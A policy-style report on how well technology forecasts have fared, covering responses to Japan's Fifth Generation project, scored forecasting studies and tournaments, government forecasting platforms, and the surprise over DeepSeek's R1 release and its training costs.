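Britain sent a delegation to the 1981 conference and then started the Alvey programme, named after the chairman of the committee that proposed it. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, gives the cost as about £350 million over five years. The committee wanted the government to pay 90 percent of the cost of some projects, but ministers refused to pay more than half the cost of any industrial work because they feared companies would otherwise have too little at stake. By July 1985, the government had allocated £133 million of its £200 million contribution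 to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985).

In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) asks why a government that advocated withdrawing from the market put public money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. Japan was at least part of the reason. In a 1984 House of Lords debate, one speaker said that the launch of the Japanese programme had "marked a new epoch in IT" (Hansard, 1984). ICOT, the institute running the programme, was then less than two years into a ten-year plan and still in its initial research phase.

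### What the project delivered

ICOT built parallel computers. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's information-processing society, lists five models, the largest with 512 processors, and describes the system as the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and says the project employed around 100 young engineers.

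The Fifth Generation project cost about $38 million a year over eleven years, roughly half of MCC's budget in 1985. Kahn had warned in 1982 that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. The project alarmed Congress, but it cost less than half as much as Strategic Computing, DARPA's response to it. The comparison isn't exact, because Strategic Computing also paid for vehicles and chip production, and Japanese companies had their own research budgets.

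Japanese computer companies didn't want the results. A *New York Times* article of June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the industry had moved in a different direction and that MITI would give the software to anyone who asked, even foreigners. The newspaper contrasted this offer with the fear the project had once caused. The companies' lack of interest is much better evidence of failure than the offer, which is poor evidence because MITI had promised from the start to share the results with researchers abroad.

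One reason was that ordinary computers kept improving. If workstations doubled in speed every two years, they would be 32 times faster after ten years, and a machine designed to be 1,000 times faster than a 1982 workstation would be only about 31 times faster than a 1992 one. That is still a large advantage, but it would apply only to programs written in ICOT's language, and buyers would give up the low prices and huge stock of software available for standard machines. Before long, they could use the language without the special hardware. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared ICOT's computers with a version of the language that ran on ordinary UNIX workstations.

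The approach to AI also had limits that faster computers could not remove. People had to write the rules, and a system that worked well in one narrow field was little use in another. DARPA's researchers likewise built useful expert systems for particular jobs but failed to make a general one that could be adapted to any job. Later advances in speech recognition and translation came mostly from programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data.

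### Assessing Japan by visits and interviews

While Congress debated the Japanese threat, a small American programme began examining Japanese technology directly. George Gamota, a physicist who had overseen research at the Pentagon, thought the government knew a good deal about foreign weapons but had little reliable knowledge of foreign technology in general. He recalls in *Technology Assessment in the U.S.-Japan Context* that when a president returned from abroad with an agreement to cooperate on technology, the White House would ask every agency what it knew about the country, and officials often answered from memory.

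He persuaded the Commerce Department to act in late 1982, which led to the Japanese Technology Evaluation programme, known first as JTECH and later as JTEC. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was its main sponsor. Each study used a panel of about six American specialists from companies, universities and government. They read the literature, spent about a week visiting Japanese laboratories, presented their findings at a public workshop and wrote chapters under their own names. The Japanese hosts reviewed the drafts. If a host and an author could not agree, the statement stayed and the host's objection went into a footnote.

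In the foreword to a 1992 JTEC report on databases, NSF's Paul Herer argued that the panels were useful because judging the quality of foreign research results took experts in the field. He wrote that most public studies measured inputs such as money, staff and buildings. The alarm of 1983 had been based largely on inputs, which were still only planned.

Gamota had expected Japan to be secretive but found he was wrong. More material was available in English than Americans could use, and visitors could buy much of it at a government bookshop across the street from MITI. Other allies also had access to the Fifth Generation project. Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues (1984) spent two weeks in Japan and reported to the Canadian government in *Fifth Generation Computing 1984*. A British group visited ICOT, and Hansard (1985) records that an ICOT delegation came to Britain in return that October.

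The visits changed some minds. Gamota describes two senior American experts who were reluctant to join a panel because they thought they already knew the situation in Japan, but who completely changed their attitude once they got there. In March 1991, eleven database specialists split into small teams and visited 31 sites in a week. They concluded that the Japanese government had less influence on the direction of database research than outsiders believed, and that it supported university research poorly. Government funding did not change what companies chose to work on, although the meetings it required helped them exchange ideas with academics. The panel warned readers not to extend its findings to other fields, but the findings are hard to reconcile with the popular picture of MITI directing a whole industry towards a single goal.

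JTEC also found AI in use at Japanese companies, which a study of the national project would have missed. For *Knowledge-based systems in Japan*, Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues (1994) visited 19 sites in March 1992, as the project's ten years were ending. In a talk reported by the Stanford University News Service, Feigenbaum said that Japanese companies had made expert systems part of their normal operations with little fuss. One firm, Sekisui, was saving about $8 million a year by its own estimate. Feigenbaum had spent much of his career promoting expert systems, but unlike the plan he had described in 1983, these programs were already in daily use.

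Three JTEC studies covered computing in general. The first came out in 1984, the 1987 study dealt almost entirely with the Fifth Generation project, and the 1990 study looked back at the project's successes and failures. For the 1990 study, a JTEC panel toured laboratories in November 1989 and compared the two countries field by field, which was much more useful than a single verdict on who was winning. The panel judged Japan equal or ahead in electronic components, data storage, supercomputers and multimedia hardware, and the United States clearly ahead in computer architecture, software and human interface design.

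The panel did less well at forecasting. It thought Japan was catching up in architecture and software, and concluded that Japan would dominate advanced computing hardware "unless new initiatives are taken in the United States". In December 1991 President Bush signed a law creating a national programme in high-performance computing. If Japan then failed to dominate, the panel could credit its own warning, so the forecast was almost impossible to prove wrong. The panel's members also came from a research community that stood to gain from new initiatives.

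Visits also depend on the hosts, who decide what visitors see and can withdraw access if relations sour. UK AISI runs that risk too with the American laboratories that let it test their models. Japan had reason to be open because it wanted recognition for its research, and Japanese organisations cited favourable JTEC reports as independent proof of its quality. The method was successful enough for its sponsors to extend it to other countries through a World Technology Evaluation Center. *JTEC/WTEC annual report and program summary* (Holdridge, 1994) describes the centre alongside the Japanese studies. A later NSF agreement assigned the centre to study the best research abroad.

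### Was the false alarm useful?

Some of the research the alarm helped fund turned out well. DARPA's speech-recognition and language programs met or exceeded their targets, and its money helped turn parallel computers into working products. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that one planning program, DART, saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI, though they give no calculation. Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. He writes that before the project, European companies and universities had little contact even within one country.

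Strategic Computing's main promises fared worse. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and by the early 1990s it had quietly replaced the goal of machine intelligence with faster computing. Thinking Machines, the start-up that built the program's best-known parallel computer, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Roland and Shiman say the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, and they give Strategic Computing part of the credit. But they add that even some of the program's supporters thought Japan had been on the wrong path before the United States responded. If they were right, much of that growth would have happened anyway.

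The good research may not have needed a Japanese threat. President Reagan was already raising military spending, and Kahn believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for rapid progress whatever Japan did. The alarm probably brought more money, sooner. It also rewarded the people who had exaggerated, which sets a bad example for any office whose warnings officials need to trust.

The Fifth Generation project may also have affected what the Pentagon's Strategic Computing money bought. In December 1984 a Pentagon advisory board published its review of the programme. One member, Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important mainframe, thought the programme put too much emphasis on glamorous and speculative AI. He wanted the military to back "super microcomputers", powerful versions of the small machines that the commercial market was already improving.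 By then DARPA had committed to matching Japan's ambitions, and it later bought its researchers special-purpose AI computers just as the rest of the field was switching to ordinary workstations.

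## How scored technology forecasts have fared

The Soviet and Japanese cases are well known because the forecasts went wrong, so they cannot show how often such forecasts are right. Measuring that requires comparing a large set of forecasts, including the dull ones, with what happened. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence agencies do not track their accuracy, so they do not know how good their forecasts are or which biases their analysts have.

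### The Brier score

The usual measure for forecasts stated as probabilities is the Brier score. Write each forecast as a number f between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference over N forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. (Some studies add up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles the figures.)

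Suppose an analyst gives an 80 percent chance that a new export ban is imposed, 30 percent that a data centre opens and 90 percent that a model is released, and only the ban happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.31. Because of the one confident mistake, this is worse than the 0.25 the analyst would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. An analyst who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen. But the score can be calculated only if forecasters give numerical probabilities. The 1957 estimate of how many missiles the Soviets "could" have can't be scored, because "could" doesn't specify a probability.

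### Forecasts of political events

Some of the best evidence on how accurately working intelligence analysts forecast comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished versions. Two experts from outside the analysts' division worked out what had happened in each case.

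The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes broke the score down as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A person who knew only the overall percentage of events that happened, and gave that as every forecast, would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on this by 0.182 because they could tell which events would happen and which would not. They lost 0.016 because their percentages did not quite match how often the events occurred.

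Most of that loss came from overly cautious forecasts, especially on difficult or important questions. Raising every 75 percent forecast to 90 percent and every 90 percent forecast to 100, with similar changes at the low end, cut the average mismatch from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

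The score excludes about a sixth of the forecasts because the analysts had used words such as "could" instead of numbers. Counting each of these as a 50 percent forecast raised the score only to 0.097. A bigger problem is that nobody else answered the same questions. One forecast gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, and an attentive newspaper reader might have given the same estimate.

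A tournament solves that problem by having forecasters answer identical questions. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran one with five research teams. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and colleagues describe more than 200 of the questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Their own team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It recruited volunteers and combined their answers mathematically, and its best methods put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. That is lower than the Canadian figure, but the questions were different, so it doesn't mean the volunteers were worse forecasters.

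The project also formed teams of "superforecasters", volunteers with unusually good records. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that these teams beat prediction markets, in which people trade on whether an event will happen, by 15 to 30 percent. The percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score.

It is less clear whether volunteers can beat professionals who have secret information. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers outperformed the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market by 25 to 30 percent. The figure comes from an interview with Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project. Analysts bet in that market in their spare time, so the result does not show that volunteers were more accurate than the reports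 those analysts write.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the classified prediction market with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so other analysts had to estimate the numbers they implied. The study would not have needed these estimates if the agencies had given numerical probabilities. In a reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel pointed out that the analysts' estimates closely tracked their own opinions, so the study may not have measured the reports' accuracy at all. The analysts' personal forecasts, made after they saw the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's.

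### Forecasts of new technology

Long-range technology forecasts seldom come with probabilities, so researchers score them in other ways. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare around 2020. The sources include a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge, using a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction scored 1 if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the developed world.

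The average mark was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found a similar split in predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the computing and communications predictions were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

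Forecasters seem to be much better at predicting which technologies will arrive than when they will arrive. The score of 0.76 was fairly easy to reach because Kott and Perconti excluded vague predictions, removed caveats from the rest, and gave full marks when a technology arrived early. A forecast that armies would have a sensor in 2020 would have counted as entirely right even if they had been using it since 2005. Fye and colleagues were much stricter about dates. They allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast period, or six years either way for a 20-year forecast, and found that only 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

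Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, an omission they call a profound limitation. The study therefore provides little evidence about missed warnings, which may be the most important error an AI observatory can make.

From 2010 to 2016, IARPA tried to catch such technologies early through a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). According to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, human experts needed a lot of time to spot an emerging technology, and few people checked their judgments against events. FUSE was meant to speed up detection by having computers read scientific papers and patents in bulk. When the programme launched, its manager, Murdick (2010), asked researchers in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition* for indicators based on patterns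 that change over time. One such indicator might be a new technical term spreading quickly from one research group to many.

The work produced usable tools. *An indicator of technical emergence* presents a program that calculates a family of emergence indicators for any chosen topic. It also gives example results, but examples are much weaker evidence than a score. To judge a system like FUSE, a buyer would need to know how many of the topics it flagged came to nothing and how many important ones it missed. CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, which proposes a later method combining paper data with human judgment, states that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions.

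### Forecasts of AI progress

The record of scored forecasts is better for AI than for most technologies because developers constantly test their models on public benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach over the next four years. On MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics competitions, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent by mid-2022, and the actual score was 50.3 percent. A single model, Minerva, raised the best score from 7 percent to 50.

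The largest test of this kind began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants forecast dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, as well as progress in AI, and tried to persuade each other. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the results AI achieved.

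| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If the question is scored as yes-or-no, a forecast of 2.3 percent gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6 percent gets 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

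The experts' other three forecasts were better. When people forecast test scores well, about one result in four lands in the top quarter of their expected range. The experts' figures for MATH and MMLU roughly fit that pattern, and their forecast for QuALITY was nearly right. The superforecasters were too pessimistic on all four benchmarks.

The same people were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected clean energy to advance faster than it did. In 2024 machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and typical individuals in both did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

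Later forecasts have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In one round, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

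In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median member of each group thought that 80 percent likely, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

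Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. Even so, AI progress quickly caught up with one of their new forecasts. The panel predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, the evaluation group METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

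### Why skill at political questions may not carry over

Most political questions ask whether something will change within a few months, and usually it does not. A forecaster might be asked every month for four years whether one country will invade another, and answer 2 percent each time. If the invasion comes in the last month, the forecaster's average Brier score is still 0.02, which is excellent, although the forecasts gave no warning. Superforecasters do much more than bet on the status quo, but a large part of their method is to start from how often something has happened before.

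That history is much less useful when a new model can raise a score by 43 percentage points. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, before most of them had taken account of Minerva, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would score above 55 percent on MATH by 2024. It passed that mark in 2023. AI questions are also closely linked, because a better language model tends to do better on every test. A forecaster who underestimates the model will therefore be wrong on all of those questions, whereas mistakes about Russian politics and the price of oil are more likely to cancel out.

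Outside forecasters may also lack the most important fact, and skill in weighing public evidence cannot fully make up for that. One participant in the 2022 tournament, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*, said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. An observatory with access to developers' unreleased models has this advantage over a crowd of volunteers.

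Forecasters can fairly reply that their critics rarely have a better method. The AI experts also gave the Olympiad result less than a 10 percent chance. Forecasters who publish numbers can discover that they lean in one direction and correct for it, which is harder with vague predictions because the failed ones are easy to forget. Steinhardt says that he and other experts he knew had underestimated progress in 2022, so he published forecasts for the following year on two questions. Both results fell comfortably within the range he expected, and Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than he did. Two questions forecast one year ahead are limited evidence, but they suggest that the jumps are not completely unpredictable.

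The reply is much weaker for distant events. FRI found no link between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so a minister cannot use a good record to decide whose date for AGI to trust. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that ordinary tournaments work poorly for long-term questions because the answers come too slowly for anyone to learn from them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Such tournaments would suit an observatory well, since decisions on export controls often depend on what rivals can do within about that time.

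### Government forecasting platforms

The United States has started many forecasting programmes and closed most of them. Ciocca and colleagues list more than a dozen since 1994, including one that closed in 2003, the year it opened, after a public outcry about betting on national security. They blame the failures partly on researchers who improved the science of forecasting without a particular user in mind.

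The best-known recent American platform has also closed. It began as Foretell at CSET and became INFER at the University of Maryland. RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Among other things, the initiative asked forecasters about China's ability to make lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, so that RAND's researchers could compare the answers with their own. The platform's website is now an archive of about 200,000 forecasts by 3,433 people.

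The published scores rank forecasters but don't measure how accurate their forecasts were. The leaderboards use relative Brier scores, which compare forecasters with one another. By that measure, a selected group of 50 beat the wider crowd in 2024, but the crowd itself may have forecast poorly. The archive records the outcomes of 298 questions and the crowd's changing forecast for each, so a researcher could calculate how accurate the crowd was and whether it did worse on technology than on politics.

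Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020 under the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. INFER (2023) put its membership at 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. Far fewer took part regularly: The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported about 200 participants a month in the first year, using only public information. In 2023 Cosmic Bazaar and INFER asked their members the same questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. That exercise closed at the start of 2024, and public sources don't make clear whether the British platform is still running.

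Its accuracy is also hard to judge. Charlie Edwards, who trained British intelligence analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so competitors were "incredibly accurate". But in any large group a few people will have excellent scores partly by luck. A fair test would pick the best 20 in one year and score their forecasts in the next.

Such platforms may soon need fewer people. Four of the five teams in IARPA's tournament struggled to find and keep enough volunteers, because updating forecasts takes time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on the Metaculus leaderboard.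 An observatory could already use AI systems to update hundreds of forecasts every day at little cost, but it would still have to check whether they underestimate AI progress as people have.

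## DeepSeek's releases and the surprise of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and investors were selling technology shares. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its value that day. According to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, this was the largest one-day loss for any company in US history.

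American officials had underestimated DeepSeek, as they had underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb program before its first test in 1949, but DeepSeek had been publishing its methods. Many people then overreacted, partly because they misread the training cost of about $6 million.

### What was public before January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, and all were large technology firms.

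| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 2023 | High-Flyer founds DeepSeek; Chinese media profile it |
| January 2024 | A paper on DeepSeek's version of the "mixture of experts" design |
| May 2024 | V2, with a new way to save memory |
| November 2024 | A preview of R1, with test results |
| December 2024 | V3 and its technical report, including the training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 |

Each release built on earlier ones. V2 compressed the data a model has to store about a conversation while it writes a reply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the saving at about 93 percent in *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. V3 combined this method with a mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many smaller networks and uses only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, a word or piece of a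 word. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as performing comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models from mid-2024.

To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further by rewarding correct answers, which taught it to work through long problems step by step. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 scored 65.9 percent on a programming benchmark and o1 scored 63.4. R1 was slightly behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 to 75.7) and far behind on obscure facts (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

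### Who had noticed

Specialists had been following DeepSeek, and SemiAnalysis had written about it for months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that his company noticed V3 when it came out and that V3 was a more important innovation than R1. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

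Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said they were surprised. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The day after the market fell, Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that his press secretary had said the National Security Council was looking into it. Tim Fist pointed out in testimony to a House committee that DeepSeek's research had been public and its reliance on American chips known.

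The Washington Times (2025) reported a talk by OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, who said that before the company released its first reasoning model, it told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, within that estimate, but OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to catch up first.

The failure therefore came mostly from inattention. An analyst could have downloaded V2 in May 2024, tested it and read how DeepSeek built it, without any secret intelligence. Analysis also failed if people assumed that Chinese laboratories could only imitate American ones. Poor intelligence collection was a problem mainly for estimating how many chips DeepSeek owned, which outsiders still dispute.

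The signs were less obvious than they can seem in hindsight. The Cipher Brief lists flattering profiles in the Chinese press, a "massive" office of 1,950 square metres, and a programme in DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, that gave model developers up to about $34 million a year towards computing costs. Many Chinese start-ups that failed probably also had good press and office space. High-Flyer's chips were a much better indicator, because a search for companies with 10,000 A100s would have turned up only five.

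Most of what US intelligence agencies wrote about DeepSeek is still secret. Some analysts may have warned of its progress in reports that never reached anyone senior. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Eisenhower had received warnings about Sputnik, but there is no public evidence that Biden or Trump had received one about DeepSeek by January 2025.

Investors missed the public evidence as well. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month before the market fell, and R1 had been available for a week. DeepSeek's app became hugely popular over the weekend before the drop. Amodei suspects people found R1 interesting partly because it showed its reasoning, while OpenAI's o1 showed only the final answer.

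### How DeepSeek calculated $6 million

The figure comes from the V3 technical report, which counts GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed that renting one would cost $2 an hour:

- main training: 14.8 trillion tokens × 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion = 2,664,000 GPU-hours
- training on longer texts: 119,000 GPU-hours
- final adjustments to make a usable chatbot: 5,000 GPU-hours
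- total: 2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The main training would take 2,048 chips about 54 days, which matches DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. The amount of computation is also plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported hours, each chip would need to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the H800's maximum speed at 16-bit precision. This check depends on DeepSeek's count of 14.8 trillion tokens, which outsiders cannot verify.

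Some commentators dismissed DeepSeek's results as Chinese propaganda. CSIS rejects this because researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of them.

DeepSeek did not hide the limits of its figure. The technical report specifies that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. It also leaves out:

- the salaries of DeepSeek's staff, about 150 people by SemiAnalysis's count
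- the purchase of chips and the construction of data centres (DeepSeek mostly ran its own, so the $2 rent is notional)
- the collection and preparation of data
- failed or abandoned attempts at earlier models, though DeepSeek says the final run itself needed no restarts
- the training of R1, and probably of the earlier reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3

News reports often left out these qualifications. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, said that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million developing its model and called this "peanuts" beside the billions that American companies had invested. That compares the cost of one training run with the cost of whole companies. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, so comparing training costs alone makes V3 several times cheaper, not hundreds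 of times.

Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than the usual trend would predict. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the American models and, in his view, was enough worse to halve the expected cost again, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. Multiplying DeepSeek's $5.6 million by eight gives about $45 million, roughly what Amodei said Sonnet cost to train.

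He had an interest in playing down a competitor, and he did not give Sonnet's exact cost. His result also depends on his guess about the trend. At the 1.68-fold yearly improvement that his team estimated in 2020, V3 should have cost about 30 percent as much as the American models, and $5.6 million would look much more impressive. But CSIS, which used an estimate of threefold a year, also concluded that the savings were expected and that the only surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had achieved them. An observatory could have used the cost trend to predict roughly when somebody would train such a model cheaply, but not which laboratory would do it.

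### What DeepSeek spent in total

SemiAnalysis published the best-known outside estimate on 31 January 2025.

| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training | $5.576 million | DeepSeek |
| R1's additional training | $0.294 million | DeepSeek |
| Chips bought over the company's history | More than $500 million | SemiAnalysis |
| All servers | About $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| Operating the servers | $944 million | SemiAnalysis |

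SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of that total. But $1.6 billion overstates the cost of V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two firms also used them for trading, research and serving customers.

The estimate changed as other people repeated it. The 50,000 chips were supposedly a mix of H100s, the H800s that Nvidia made for China, and the less powerful H20s. Amodei said in some interviews that they were all H100s, but later corrected this. Lennart Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, described a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. CSET cited SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel for a figure of at least 20,000 chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s. Most of these figures came from one firm, which relied on anonymous industry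 sources, though a reader might have taken them for separate estimates that roughly agreed.

The mixture matters because the United States never allowed Nvidia to sell H100s to China. CSIS notes that DeepSeek would have had good reason to conceal any it used. It also cites evidence that DeepSeek told the truth about V3. Many of the model's engineering tricks make most sense on chips that exchange data slowly, as H800s do, though that does not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

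In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 alongside a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. An experimental version called R1-Zero took 101,000 hours, R1 itself took 41,000, and preparing training examples took 5,000. SemiAnalysis had suggested in January that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's computing needs because doing so would reveal how many chips it had. The published figure is about 5 percent of V3's, which fits Amodei's guess that R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed.

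It also leaves out earlier experiments, including tests of the method on a smaller model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this sum was in addition to about $6 million spent on V3, but its subheading still said the firm had made the model for $300,000.

### Had export controls failed?

Within days, commentators drew opposite conclusions about American chip controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. It reasoned that engineers who could not buy unlimited computing power had learned to use it efficiently, and that once China could also make advanced chips, it would have both advantages. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* likewise described R1 as "contrary to what export controls promised".

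DeepSeek's engineering gives this argument some support. The company arranged V3's training so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which hid nearly all the delay from those exchanges. It had an obvious reason to do this, since Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800 chips to comply with American export rules.

Efficient training would have saved DeepSeek money even without export controls. High-Flyer also came from high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily on faster computers so they can act a few billionths of a second before their competitors. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that American companies constantly look for efficiency gains too. They can also copy the methods DeepSeek published and use them on many more chips.

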